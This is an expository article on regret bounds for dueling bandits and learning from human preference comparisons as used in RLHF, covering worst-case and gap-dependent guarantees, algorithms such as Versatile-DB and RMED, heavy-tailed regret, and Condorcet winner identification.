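# Worst-case and gap-dependent regret in learning from human preference comparisons

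## Comparisons, gaps and regret

In learning from preference comparisons, a machine learning system infers what people want from their choices between two options, rather than from scores or worked examples. Developers of language models rely heavily on this method. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then shifts the model toward the kind of answer they chose. Search engines and recommender systems can learn from similar choices. The mathematical study of the problem is called dueling bandits, after *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* by Yue, Broder and colleagues. A "bandit" here is a slot machine with several arms. The learner pulls one arm at a time, sees a payoff, and has to balance trying unfamiliar arms against pulling the arm that has paid best so far. In the dueling version, it pulls two arms at once and sees only which one won, not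 a payoff.

People find comparisons easier than ratings. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee note in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) that absolute scores are noisy, mean different things to different raters and are expensive to collect in bulk. But comparisons are still expensive. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, which Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues cite in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) as a sign that such data are hard to scale up.

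A learner with so few answers will choose some poor responses before it learns which are better. The total loss from those choices is called regret. Worst-case bounds apply to the hardest problem in a class, where regret typically grows like the square root of the number of rounds. Gap-dependent bounds apply to one given problem, where regret depends on how clearly the best response beats the others.

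### One round

For each prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article, the learner chooses two responses and shows them to a person, who picks one. The learner records the pair and the winner, then updates its estimate of what people prefer before the next prompt. Each comparison is called a duel. Its result is noisy, so the same two summaries may produce the opposite answer if shown again to the same person or to someone else.

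*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) maps this loop onto reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference training of language models. The prompt is the context, each possible response is an arm, and the annotator or user is the environment that returns a winner. The learner is the language model together with any reward model, a second network that scores each response. A policy is the rule that turns a prompt into a response, or into a probability for each response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form of RLHF as two repeated phases. In the first, the system generates pairs of responses, collects labels and fits the reward model to them. In the second, it trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, which stands in for the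 people.

In practice, many pipelines don't run one duel at a time. They collect a single large set of comparisons from a fixed model, or a few large batches, so the learner cannot use each answer to choose the next question. Liu and colleagues treat these pipelines as special cases of the same loop, run once or a few times.

### The preference matrix

Take one prompt and K candidate responses. The preference matrix P lists, for every pair, the probability P(i, j) that a person prefers response i to response j. The two entries for a pair add up to one, and a response against itself scores one half. For three summaries A, B and C the matrix might look like this, with each entry giving the chance that the row beats the column:

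| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Summary A beats each of the others with probability above one half, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The preference gap of another response is the amount by which A's chance of beating it exceeds one half:

Δ(i) = P(best, i) − ½

Here Δ(B) is 0.23 and Δ(C) is 0.38. A gap can be at most 0.5. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses the gap to describe how hard a problem is. The closer the gap is to zero, the more duels a learner needs to tell two options apart, and if it is exactly zero, no finite number of duels is enough. A gap of 0.23 can arise because every reader wavers between two summaries or because readers hold firm opinions that split 73 to 27.

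A Condorcet winner may not exist, because most people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *ANACONDA* (2022) lists several substitutes, including the von Neumann winner, a randomized choice that beats or ties every alternative on average. It also notes that this problem does not arise when preferences derive from a single underlying ordering of the options, as they do in the model most RLHF systems use.

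### Bradley-Terry and the log-loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a hidden number, its reward r, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(i, j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. The matrix above comes from rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same matrix, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of reward. Deb and colleagues also conclude that comparing a response with itself is a coin flip and gives no information about rewards.

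To fit a reward model, the learner searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimizes the log-loss, which is a sum over all recorded duels:

loss = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the current model scores A one unit above B, it gives A a 0.73 probability of winning. A duel that A wins adds 0.31 to the loss, and a duel that B wins adds 1.31, so each surprising result affects the fit more than an expected one. If A wins 73 duels out of 100 and the model can set the difference between these two responses freely, the loss is smallest when the difference is log(73/27), very nearly 1. A neural reward model minimizes the same loss over thousands of prompts and responses, and has to generalize to pairs nobody compared.

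The difference in reward between the best response and another is the reward gap. It is a different quantity from the preference gap, and the logistic function converts one into the other:

| Reward gap | Chance that the best response wins | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.493 |

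Near zero the curve has a slope of one quarter, so a small reward gap is about four times the preference gap. Further out the curve flattens. Moving from a reward gap of 3 to one of 5 changes the win probability by only four percentage points, and a learner therefore needs many duels to notice the change. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, measure the flattening by a constant κ, the largest value of one divided by the slope. If rewards range from −5 to 5, κ already exceeds 22,000. (Deb and colleagues use the same letter for the smallest slope itself, which is the reciprocal, so a formula with κ in it means little until one has checked the definition.)

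### What a duel costs

A duel involves two responses, and a definition of loss has to say how both of them count. The usual answer is to average. If the learner shows responses a and b in round t, its regret for that round is

½ [Δ(a) + Δ(b)]

and its cumulative regret R(T) is the sum of these losses over all T rounds. Authors who work with Bradley-Terry rewards often replace the preference gaps by reward gaps. Others, such as Sekhari and colleagues, add the two losses without halving them, which doubles every figure. These choices leave the general shape of the mathematics alone but do affect the constants, and the scale can even change which of two pairs looks worse. For the three summaries:

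| Pair shown | Regret, preference scale | Regret, reward scale | Weak regret, preference scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B and B | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| B and C | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.23 |

Showing the best summary beside the worst incurs less regret than showing the middling one twice on the preference scale, but the same regret on the reward scale. The top row shows the basic difficulty of the subject, which is that the learner learns nothing from the only pair without regret.

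Averaging over the two options suits a service in which every response reaches a user and a bad one does harm even beside a better one. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) study a more lenient measure, weak regret, which counts only the better option and so is zero whenever either option is the best one. In their example, the user of a food-delivery app loses nothing as long as her favourite restaurant is on the screen. Strong regret is zero only if both options are the best one. Chen and Frazier consider it more fitting for a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page, because each inferior ranking takes up space. A chatbot that asks its user to choose between two drafts falls somewhere between these cases. The user can take the better draft but has to read both, and, as Deb and colleagues observe, someone who repeatedly gets two unhelpful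 answers has little reason to keep trusting the system.

None of this matters much when a company pays annotators to compare responses before release. No customer sees the bad drafts. What counts then is simple regret, the loss of the single policy that the learner hands over when the data are in:

simple regret = expected reward of the best policy − expected reward of the chosen policy

Liu and colleagues distinguish between a deployed assistant that keeps learning from its users and a team that trains a model with paid annotators. The assistant should keep cumulative regret low, since the quality of every response matters. The team wants a good final model at the lowest labelling cost, and may show annotators any pair of responses, however poor, that helps achieve this.

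Query complexity measures this labelling effort by counting the comparisons the learner asks a person to make. It represents annotators' time and counts every duel equally, whether the options are excellent or dreadful. Busa-Fekete and colleagues, who call it sample complexity, describe the standard task, in which the learner keeps asking until it is ready to name a winner. With probability at least 1 − δ, that winner must be correct, or within a tolerance ε of correct. In the setting of Sekhari and colleagues, the learner chooses a pair in every round but decides each time whether to ask for a verdict, so regret and queries are counted separately.

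The same learner can do well on one measure and badly on another. A learner that settles on summary B after a single unlucky duel uses almost no comparisons, but it loses 0.23 in every later round, or about 2,300 over ten thousand rounds. A learner that runs a thousand duels on random pairs has high regret during them and may still finish with an excellent policy. These measures are defined on reward alone, whereas much of the recent work on language models, including *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), computes regret on reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

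### Two kinds of guarantee

A regret guarantee is a proven upper bound on a particular learner's regret. It may bound the expected regret E[R(T)], averaged over the randomness of people's answers, or it may bound the regret with high probability. The guarantee is interesting mainly because it covers problems the learner has not yet encountered.

A worst-case guarantee covers every preference matrix in a class, for instance all those with K options and a Condorcet winner, by one and the same number. Its typical form, up to logarithmic factors, is

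E[R(T)] ≤ C · √(K · T) for every P in the class

where C is a constant that depends neither on P nor on T. No gap appears on the right-hand side. Someone who knows nothing about how close the candidate responses are can still rely on the bound, and the best worst-case rate that any learner can achieve is the minimax rate.

A gap-dependent guarantee also holds for every matrix in its class, but the number changes with the matrix:

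E[R(T)] ≤ C · Σ log(T) / Δ(i), summed over every option except the best

The logarithm grows very slowly, so on a fixed problem the loss almost stops accumulating. But the gap is in the denominator, so the total loss rises as the gap shrinks. Each mistake in a near-tie adds less loss, but the learner needs many more duels to detect the difference.

The worst-case and gap-dependent bounds can differ widely. With ten options, a million rounds and C = 1, the worst-case bound is about 3,160. If all nine inferior options have a preference gap of 0.23, the gap-dependent bound is about 540, so the worst-case bound is nearly six times as high as it needs to be. If all nine gaps are 0.01, the gap-dependent bound rises to about 12,400. This bound is valid but uninformative, because a learner that showed inferior options in every round would lose only 10,000.

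Each prompt has its own gap. Sekhari and colleagues define Δ as the smallest gap over all prompts, measured on the reward scale under Bradley-Terry. A single prompt with two almost equally good answers is therefore enough to bring Δ close to zero.

Ideally, a learner would satisfy both bounds without knowing the gaps in advance. Sekhari and colleagues call such a guarantee the "best of both worlds". Theirs has the form min{√T, d/Δ}, leaving out logarithms and the number of options. Here d is the eluder dimension of the class of reward functions, a measure of how many times a learner that has fitted all past data can still be wrong about new data. The guarantee holds for prompts in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, but it assumes that people's preferences stay fixed.

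Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, use "best of both worlds" in a different sense. In one of their worlds the preference matrix never changes, and in the other an adversary may replace it in every round. Without being told which world it is in, the learner must achieve regret of order K log(T)/Δ in the fixed world, where Δ is the smallest gap, and of order √(K·T) in the adversarial world, where the benchmark is the best single option in hindsight. Since an adversary could choose to keep the matrix fixed, such a learner also has both rates on fixed problems. But a learner with both rates for fixed preferences may have no guarantee once preferences begin to change.

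## Proofs for a fixed set of options

The simplest setting has one prompt and a fixed list of K candidate responses. The learner does not need to generalize, so its only difficulty is the noise in people's answers. Two responses are enough to produce both the worst-case and the gap-dependent rate.

### Two options and one gap

Suppose option A beats option B with probability ½ + Δ. The learner knows the size of Δ but not which option is better. It compares them n times, picks the one that won more often, and shows that option against itself for the rest of the T rounds.

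Each of the n duels costs Δ/2, because one of the two options on show is B. If the learner then picks A, it loses nothing more. If it picks B, it loses Δ in every remaining round. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of picking B at no more than exp(−2nΔ²). With n = ln T / (2Δ²) that chance falls to 1/T, so wrong choices add at most T × Δ × 1/T = Δ to the expected regret. Nearly all the loss comes from the duels themselves:

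regret ≈ ln T / (2Δ²) × Δ/2 = ln T / (4Δ)

For very small gaps, the required number of duels exceeds T. The learner then compares A with B in every round and loses TΔ/2 in total. With a million rounds the figures are:

| Gap Δ | A's chance of winning | Duels before committing | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 173 | 17 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 17,300 | 173 |
| 0.005 | 50.5% | 276,000 | 691 |
| 0.0026 | 50.26% | 1,000,000 | 1,300 |
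| 0.001 | 50.1% | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 50.01% | 1,000,000 | 50 |

Regret is small when the gap Δ is large, because the learner soon identifies the better option, and when Δ is tiny, because the wrong option is almost as good. The worst gap lies in between, where the learner needs all T rounds to become sure. Setting ln T / (2Δ²) equal to T gives Δ = √(ln T / (2T)) and a regret of √(T ln T / 8), or about 1,300. This matches the worst-case rate √T up to a logarithmic factor.

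The logarithm is avoidable. Near the peak, a wrong choice adds little regret, so a learner with an error probability of 1/T uses more duels than it needs. If its error probability is 1/(TΔ²) instead, and it picks at random when Δ is below 1/√T, its regret is at most roughly √T (1,000 here) for every gap.

### How each bound misleads

For two options and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 1,400 regardless of the gap. The learner above loses 17 when 70 percent of verdicts favour A. Worst-case bounds alone would not distinguish it from a learner that loses 1,400 on the same easy choice.

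A gap-dependent bound also has the opposite weakness, which is that it grows as the gap closes. This is easy to fix because no learner can lose more than Δ per round, so the regret is at most the smaller of TΔ and ln T / (4Δ). The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at ½√(T ln T), which is about 1,860 for a million rounds. A bound of the form log T / Δ therefore always implies a decent worst-case bound.

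Many older algorithms have weaker guarantees that include an extra term of order 1/Δ². The smaller of TΔ and 1/Δ² is largest at Δ = T^(−1/3), where both equal T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that gap is 0.01 and the worst-case bound is 10,000, ten times √T. Saha and Gaillard point out that the existing finite-time bounds for problems with a Condorcet winner had this weakness.

The extra 1/Δ² term is easy to overlook because it need not grow with T, and so disappears from results stated for T going to infinity. But log T / Δ exceeds 1/Δ² only when ln T exceeds 1/Δ, which requires more than 10^43 rounds at a gap of 0.01.

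The T^(2/3) bound is only an upper limit, so the algorithm's actual regret may still grow no faster than √T on every problem. Showing that its regret does grow as T^(2/3) would require finding a problem on which this happens.

### Why no learner can do much better

The worst-case lower bound comes from pairs of problems that no learner can tell apart within T rounds. In one problem option A is better by Δ, and in the other option B is better by Δ, with Δ close to 1/√T. Distinguishing them takes on the order of 1/Δ² duels, which is about T. In at least one of the two problems, the learner therefore shows the wrong option in a constant fraction of rounds and loses a constant times TΔ, or √T. With K options, the hard problems have one option that is slightly better than K − 1 equal ones. Each option receives only about T/K duels, enough to reveal gaps above √(K/T). If the gap is slightly below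 that, the learner can't detect it, and the loss is of order T × √(K/T) = √(KT).

Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, state this lower bound for preferences that can change between rounds. For fixed preferences, it follows from a theorem by Saad, Carpentier and colleagues in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*. The theorem concerns problems in which the best option beats every other by the same Δ. Any learner's weak regret reaches order K/Δ on at least one of these problems once T exceeds a multiple of K/Δ². Setting Δ to order √(K/T) gives a bound of order √(KT). The bound also holds for ordinary regret, which is never smaller than weak regret.

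For a given problem the lower bound is logarithmic. Yue and colleagues had shown that regret must grow like K log T, and Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out the constant. To rule out an option i by comparing it with an option j that beats it, a learner needs about

log T / d(P(i, j), ½) duels

Here d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results accumulate as evidence that the true probability is not one half. For a small gap it is about 2Δ². Each such duel costs the average of the gaps of i and j, and the learner may use whichever opponent j makes the total cheapest. Summed over all inferior options, this gives

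R(T) ≥ log T × Σ min over j of [Δ(i) + Δ(j)] / [2 d(P(i, j), ½)]

for large T. With two options and a small gap the formula reduces to ln T / (4Δ), the same as in the worked example. The agreement is partly luck. A learner that really knew Δ could stop as soon as one option had built up a long enough lead, and would need only about a quarter as many duels on average.

Suppose A is best and the learner compares B with it only nine tenths as often as the formula requires. The proof again changes the problem slightly, so that B narrowly beats A. The results that led the learner to dismiss B can also occur in the altered problem, with probability about T^(−0.9). When they do, the learner ignores B, now the best option, for nearly all T rounds and loses a small fixed amount in each. Its expected loss is therefore of order T × T^(−0.9) = T^0.1, which grows faster than log T.

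This argument produces a contradiction only if the learner is assumed to do well on the altered problem. Komiyama and colleagues therefore require it to be "strongly consistent", meaning that its regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. Without such a condition the bound would be false, because a learner that compares A with itself in every round has no regret when A is best. That learner fails the condition because its regret is proportional to T when another option is best. The theorem also excludes a learner that guarantees only √T regret on every problem, but the same argument shows that this learner still needs about half as many duels as the theorem requires. The √(KT) bound needs no such condition because it refers to the worst problem in a class.

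The choice of opponent in the formula can greatly affect the regret. Komiyama and colleagues give an example with four options in which A beats each of the others with probability 0.6, while B, C and D beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.9. Ruling out B by comparing it with A adds about 2.5 × ln T to the regret. Comparing B with the option that beats it 90 percent of the time adds only 0.27 × ln T, even though neither option is the best. The choice seems to matter less in real data. For six ranking methods from a search engine for scientific papers, the Condorcet winner was the opponent with the lowest regret in every case. There were exceptions among sixteen ranking methods evaluated on a Microsoft dataset, but using the Condorcet winner instead changed the regret by less than 1.2 percent on average.

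Such exceptions cannot occur under the Bradley-Terry model, because the option with the highest reward beats each of the others by more than any other opponent does, and showing it adds no regret. For small gaps, the lower bound is then a quarter of the usual sum of log T / Δ(i).

Komiyama and colleagues also built a learner, RMED, whose regret matches their lower bound, including the constant. As T grows, no consistent learner can do better on a fixed problem. For each option, RMED adds up the evidence from all rivals that have beaten that option so far, which gives a likelihood that the option is the Condorcet winner. It keeps testing every option whose likelihood has not fallen too far behind the leader's. But Saha and Gaillard note that RMED's regret bound has large constant terms, of order K² and 1/Δ². By the calculation above, that proof guarantees only regret of order T^(2/3) in the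 worst case.

### Elimination by round robin

Saha and Gaillard start with a simple learner that avoids the 1/Δ² term. It keeps a list of active options and always compares the active pair with the fewest duels. For each pair, it computes the observed win rate and adds a margin of √(log(Kt/δ) / n), where n is the number of duels between the two options and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. It removes an option as soon as its win rate plus the margin is below one half against some active rival.

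The Condorcet winner survives, because with probability at least 1 − δ all the margins are wide enough. An inferior option with gap Δ(i) survives only while the margin is at least Δ(i)/2, which means at most about 4 log(KT/δ) / Δ(i)² duels against the winner. In a round robin it meets its other rivals about equally often. Charging each duel to the worse of the two options gives a regret of at most

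K²/2 + 4 Σ (i − 1) log(KT/δ) / Δ(i)

with the options in order of increasing gap. The factor i − 1 counts the rivals that each option meets, and it makes the bound larger than the ideal one by up to a factor of K. Saha and Gaillard report that they could not remove it with the usual methods.

The same analysis yields a worst-case bound. An option that has survived n duels with the winner must have a gap of at most √(4 log(KT/δ) / n). Substituting this expression for every gap in the sum bounds the regret by 2K√(T log(KT/δ)) for T ≥ K². This simple learner thus achieves both the gap-dependent and worst-case rates in T with high probability, not only on average. Only its dependence on the number of options is suboptimal.

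### Two bandit learners playing each other

Saha and Gaillard reduce the problem to ordinary bandits to remove the extra factor of K. Two bandit learners each choose one option in every round, and a person compares them. The learner whose option loses receives a loss of 1, and the other receives 0. Each learner needs only its own choices and losses.

Their losses always add up to exactly 1. Suppose instead that both had played some benchmark option k against the opponents they actually faced, a and b. Their expected losses would then have added up to 2 − P(k, a) − P(k, b). The difference between the two sums is

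1 − [2 − P(k, a) − P(k, b)] = P(k, a) + P(k, b) − 1

If k is the Condorcet winner, this equals Δ(a) + Δ(b), which is twice the regret of the duel. The expected regret of the pair is therefore the average of two ordinary bandit regrets, so any bound that holds for both of them also holds for the pair.

Ailon and colleagues had proposed this reduction in 2014 for preferences that derive from underlying utilities. Extending it is difficult because each learner's opponent keeps changing its behaviour. B may look good to one learner while the opponent is still trying poor options, then bad once the opponent has settled on A. Standard bandit algorithms with logarithmic regret assume that each arm's payoffs have a fixed distribution, so their guarantees do not apply. Algorithms for adversarial losses do apply, but typically guarantee only √(KT) regret. Saha and Gaillard needed an algorithm with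 both the adversarial guarantee and logarithmic regret on easy problems, so they used Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin had published in 2021.

### The Tsallis-regularized learner

Tsallis-INF estimates the total loss that each option would have incurred so far. It receives a loss only for the option it chooses, so it divides that loss by the probability of choosing that option, which makes the estimates correct on average. For example, if it chose an option with probability 1/10, it multiplies the loss by ten.

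In each round the algorithm picks the probabilities that minimize estimated loss plus a penalty, the regularizer, that discourages it from neglecting any option. The penalty uses the square roots of the probabilities and grows like √t. The probability of an inferior option is then roughly proportional to t divided by the square of how far its estimated loss exceeds the leader's. On a fixed problem that difference grows like Δt, so the probability falls like 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds the option therefore appears about log T / Δ² times, and each appearance adds regret of order Δ, for a total of about log T / Δ. The algorithm does not need to know Δ to achieve this.

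The formal proof obtains both rates from one inequality. If p(i, t) is the probability of choosing option i in round t, the regret is, leaving out constants and smaller terms, at most

Σ √(p(i, t) / t), summed over all rounds and all options except the best

The probabilities in a round add up to at most one, so their square roots add up to at most √K. The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T. Multiplying the two gives the worst-case rate √(KT), which holds even if preferences change.

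When preferences are fixed, the regret also equals the sum of p(i, t) × Δ(i). One can therefore write R as 2R − R, use the inequality for 2R and the exact expression for the R subtracted from it, and obtain

R ≤ Σ [2√(p(i, t) / t) − p(i, t) × Δ(i)]

For any p, the bracket is at most 1/(Δ(i) × t), which it reaches at p = 1/(Δ(i)² × t). Summing over rounds gives log T / Δ(i) for each inferior option. This step is called self-bounding because the regret appears on both sides of the inequality and so limits itself. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) describes the general pattern for ordinary bandits and related problems. A worst-case rate of √T goes with a gap-dependent rate of log T / Δ, and T^(2/3) goes with log T / Δ².

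Saha and Gaillard named the combined algorithm Versatile-DB. It has three guarantees:

| Preferences | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Any sequence, even one set by an adversary | 4√(KT) + 1 |
| Fixed, with a Condorcet winner | Σ (4 log T + 12) / Δ(i), plus smaller terms |
| Fixed, with corrupted results | The bound for fixed preferences, plus 2C |

For ten options and a million rounds, the worst-case bound is about 12,650. The bound for fixed preferences is about 2,700 if all nine gaps are 0.23, and the two bounds are equal when all nine gaps are about 0.048. These numbers deserve some caution because the appendix includes a term of order K log T that the theorem omits. Gaps never exceed one half, so this term doesn't change the order of growth.

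In the third row, C measures the total amount by which an adversary has altered the results of duels. The bound for an earlier algorithm for this setting, by Agarwal and colleagues, multiplies C by K²/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, while the bound here multiplies C by 2. The guarantee is useful when corruption is rare, because if a constant share of all verdicts is corrupt, both C and the bound grow in proportion to T. Random errors are less harmful. If annotators accidentally mark the wrong answer in 20 percent of duels, every gap shrinks to 0.6 of its size, and the bound for fixed preferences rises by a factor of about 2.8.

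### What remains of the trade-off

When preferences are fixed and there is a Condorcet winner, Versatile-DB achieves both the worst-case rate of √(KT) and the gap-dependent rate, the sum of log T / Δ(i), for expected regret, up to constant factors. Saha and Gaillard present it as the first dueling algorithm to do so.

The leading term of the upper bound, 4 log T / Δ, is still sixteen times the lower bound of log T / (4Δ) for small gaps. As T grows, RMED matches the lower bound exactly, but its known worst-case guarantee is weaker. Saad and colleagues add that the bound for Versatile-DB has the right form only if the Condorcet winner is also the strongest opponent of every other option. In the example with the circle of three, the gap-dependent lower bound is much smaller than the sum of log T / Δ(i).

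The bounds for Versatile-DB concern pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the best single option on average, so they do not limit the loss in an individual run. Saha and Gaillard cite a 2016 proof by Auer and Chiang that no ordinary bandit learner can have optimal high-probability bounds for both fixed and adversarial losses. Its bounds must include extra logarithmic factors, and Saha and Gaillard say that this carries over to duels. The conflict arises from the adversarial requirement. For fixed preferences alone, their round-robin learner has both worst-case and gap-dependent bounds that hold with high probability, though with its extra factor of K.

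### Rare runs with very large regret

Even when preferences are fixed, a learner with low average regret can have very high regret in rare runs. At a gap of 0.2, the learner in the two-option example loses about 17 in almost every run, but with a probability of at most one in a million it commits to B and loses nearly 200,000. This rare loss adds at most 0.2 to the expected regret, so an analysis of averages gives no reason to prevent it.

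Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that this is a general feature of ordinary bandit algorithms with the smallest possible logarithmic regret. For many kinds of continuous payoffs, including Gaussian ones, the regret has a very heavy tail: the probability that it exceeds x is roughly 1/x for x between small powers of T and a constant fraction of T. The mean regret grows only like log T, but the mean of the squared regret grows at least about as fast as T, so the standard deviation is at least of order √T. The spread between runs can therefore be as large as the worst-case rate even on an easy problem.

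Large regret occurs when the best arm gives low rewards in its first few plays, because an efficient algorithm then rarely tries it again. About log T low rewards are enough, and the probability of that many is a power of 1/T. The opposite mistake, overestimating an inferior arm, corrects itself because the algorithm keeps playing that arm. Sustaining that error would take on the order of T lucky results. Fan and Glynn prove that the estimates for inferior arms are still accurate in runs with large regret, which confirms that the error is in the estimate for the best arm.

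Payoffs of 0 or 1 are the closest analogue of duels, and they give regret a lighter tail than Gaussian payoffs do. Fan and Glynn derive the exact exponent for KL-UCB, an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest upper confidence limit on its mean payoff. If two arms pay off with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, the chance of a regret above x falls like x^(−1.74). The tail is heavier when the gap is small, and with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.5 the chance falls like x^(−1.06), almost the same as in the Gaussian case.

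Fan and Glynn's theorems cover ordinary bandits, not duels, and apply only to algorithms that attain the best possible constant. Nobody has shown that Versatile-DB does. Still, the mechanism is easy to recognize in dueling algorithms such as RMED, which tests an option less and less after it has lost enough duels.

A learner can reduce the risk of very large regret by exploring more, which raises its typical loss by a predictable amount. Fan and Glynn show that if an algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the probability that its regret exceeds x falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). In the two-option example, doubling the number of duels raises the typical loss from 17 to about 35 and lowers the limit on the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a million million. The smallest average regret therefore conflicts with a low risk of very large regret, even for a learner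 that has both optimal rates.

Extra exploration also helps when the assumptions about noise are wrong. Fan and Glynn find that if the best arm's payoffs vary more than the algorithm is designed for, or if successive payoffs are correlated, expected regret can grow as a power of T instead of logarithmically. Correlation is plausible in preference data, for instance when one annotator judges a long run of duels on the same prompt.

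### Weak regret

Whether the gap-dependent rate includes a logarithm depends on how regret is defined. Ordinary regret is zero only when the best option is compared with itself, which teaches the learner nothing, so the learner must keep making some comparisons that add regret to check that it has the right option. Weak regret is zero whenever the best option is in the pair. The learner can therefore keep its current favourite in every comparison and test challengers against it without adding regret, as long as the favourite really is the best. Total weak regret can then stay below a constant however long the process runs.

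Chen and Frazier's algorithm had such a constant bound, of order K²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between any two options. WR-TINF, the algorithm of Saad and colleagues, improves this to at most order K/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest gap to the Condorcet winner. WR-TINF is a modified Tsallis learner. It first makes a trial draw of two options from its current distribution. If they differ, it draws the pair for the duel from the same distribution. If they coincide, it draws one option from that distribution and the other from a flatter one, to explore more. The lower bound behind √(KT) shows that K/Δ is the best possible rate when the Condorcet winner beats every other option by the same amount and is the strongest opponent of each.

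A different strategy can do better when options lose more clearly to some other rival than to the best option. The second algorithm of Saad and colleagues, WR-EXP3-IX, looks for the opponent that beats each option most clearly. If there are 100 options, the best beats every other by 0.02, and each of the others loses to some rival by 0.4, the bound is 5,000 for WR-TINF and 1,250 for WR-EXP3-IX, leaving out constants and logarithms. But WR-EXP3-IX never shows the same option twice in one duel, so its ordinary regret grows in proportion to T. A service therefore has to decide which kind of loss its users experience before it chooses between such algorithms.

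### Multi-way duels and average performance

Some systems show a person more than two options and record only the favourite. Akash and colleagues extend both rates to this case. Their algorithm, MetaDueling, takes two options from a dueling learner, fills all m places on the screen with copies of them, and reports the winner back to the learner. When m is odd, a coin flip determines which option gets the extra place.

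Some of the comparisons on such a screen are between copies of the same option, so the winner is less informative than in a real duel. Akash and colleagues assume a choice model that averages the pairwise preferences over the m places. Under this model, every gap is multiplied by the same factor, which is two thirds for four places and never less than one half. With Versatile-DB as the underlying dueling algorithm, the regret is at most 8√(KT) + 2 in the worst case and of order Σ log T / Δ(i) for fixed preferences. These growth rates are the same as for ordinary duels, so the larger screen does not improve them. The adversarial guarantee is also limited, because it assumes that the same option is the Condorcet winner in every round and only the gaps change.

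The rates do change if the goal is to find the Borda winner, the option with the highest Borda score. An option's Borda score is its average chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. A Borda winner always exists, even when there is no Condorcet winner, as in one widely used search dataset that Akash and colleagues mention. The two winners can differ. If A beats both B and C 51 percent of the time and B beats C 99 percent of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner, with a score of 0.74 to A's 0.51. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two winners are always the same.

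For the Borda objective, Akash and colleagues give lower bounds of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) against an adversary and Σ log T / Δ(i)² for fixed preferences, where Δ(i) is now the gap in Borda scores. The T^(2/3) rate is therefore inherent in the problem here and no longer due to a weak proof. To estimate an option's Borda score, a learner must compare it with all its rivals, including terrible ones, so each of the 1/Δ² duels it needs can add a constant amount of regret instead of an amount proportional to Δ. The rates match the T^(2/3) pattern of Dann and colleagues.

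Akash and colleagues' algorithm for this objective comes within a factor of K of these bounds. It starts by treating preferences as fixed and eliminating options one by one. If the results differ too much from what fixed preferences would produce, it switches permanently to a cautious adversarial mode.

### Identifying the Condorcet winner

A team that pays annotators before release needs low query complexity more than low regret. The standard budget for naming the Condorcet winner with an error probability of at most δ is, up to logarithmic factors,

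log(1/δ) × Σ 1/Δ(i)²

This is the number of duels needed to show that the winner beats each inferior option, summed over those options. It can be very large if even one option nearly ties with the winner.

Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, use a second approach, in which the learner rules out an option by finding a rival that clearly beats it. One such rival is enough, because a Condorcet winner loses to no other option. Suppose s rivals beat option i by at least g. Finding one of them takes about K/(s × g²) duels, and confirming the result takes about log(1/δ)/g² more. Stronger rivals take fewer duels to confirm but more to find, because there are fewer of them. The hardest option to rule out adds the duels for one more search, multiplied by log(1/δ).

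Their algorithm achieves the best balance without knowing the preference matrix, and uses the standard budget when that is smaller. In each stage, it scores every remaining option by how well it does against a strong opponent and against the other options, then discards the lowest-scoring eighth. If it cannot certify a winner, it doubles its budget and starts again.

The new formula can give far fewer duels than the standard one. With 100 options, a winner that beats all others by only 0.01, and δ = 0.05, the standard formula gives about 3 million duels. If every other option loses by 0.4 to ten of its rivals, the new formula gives about 8,000. However, the guarantee leaves out logarithmic factors, one of them raised to the sixth power, and at this size they could cancel much of the difference.

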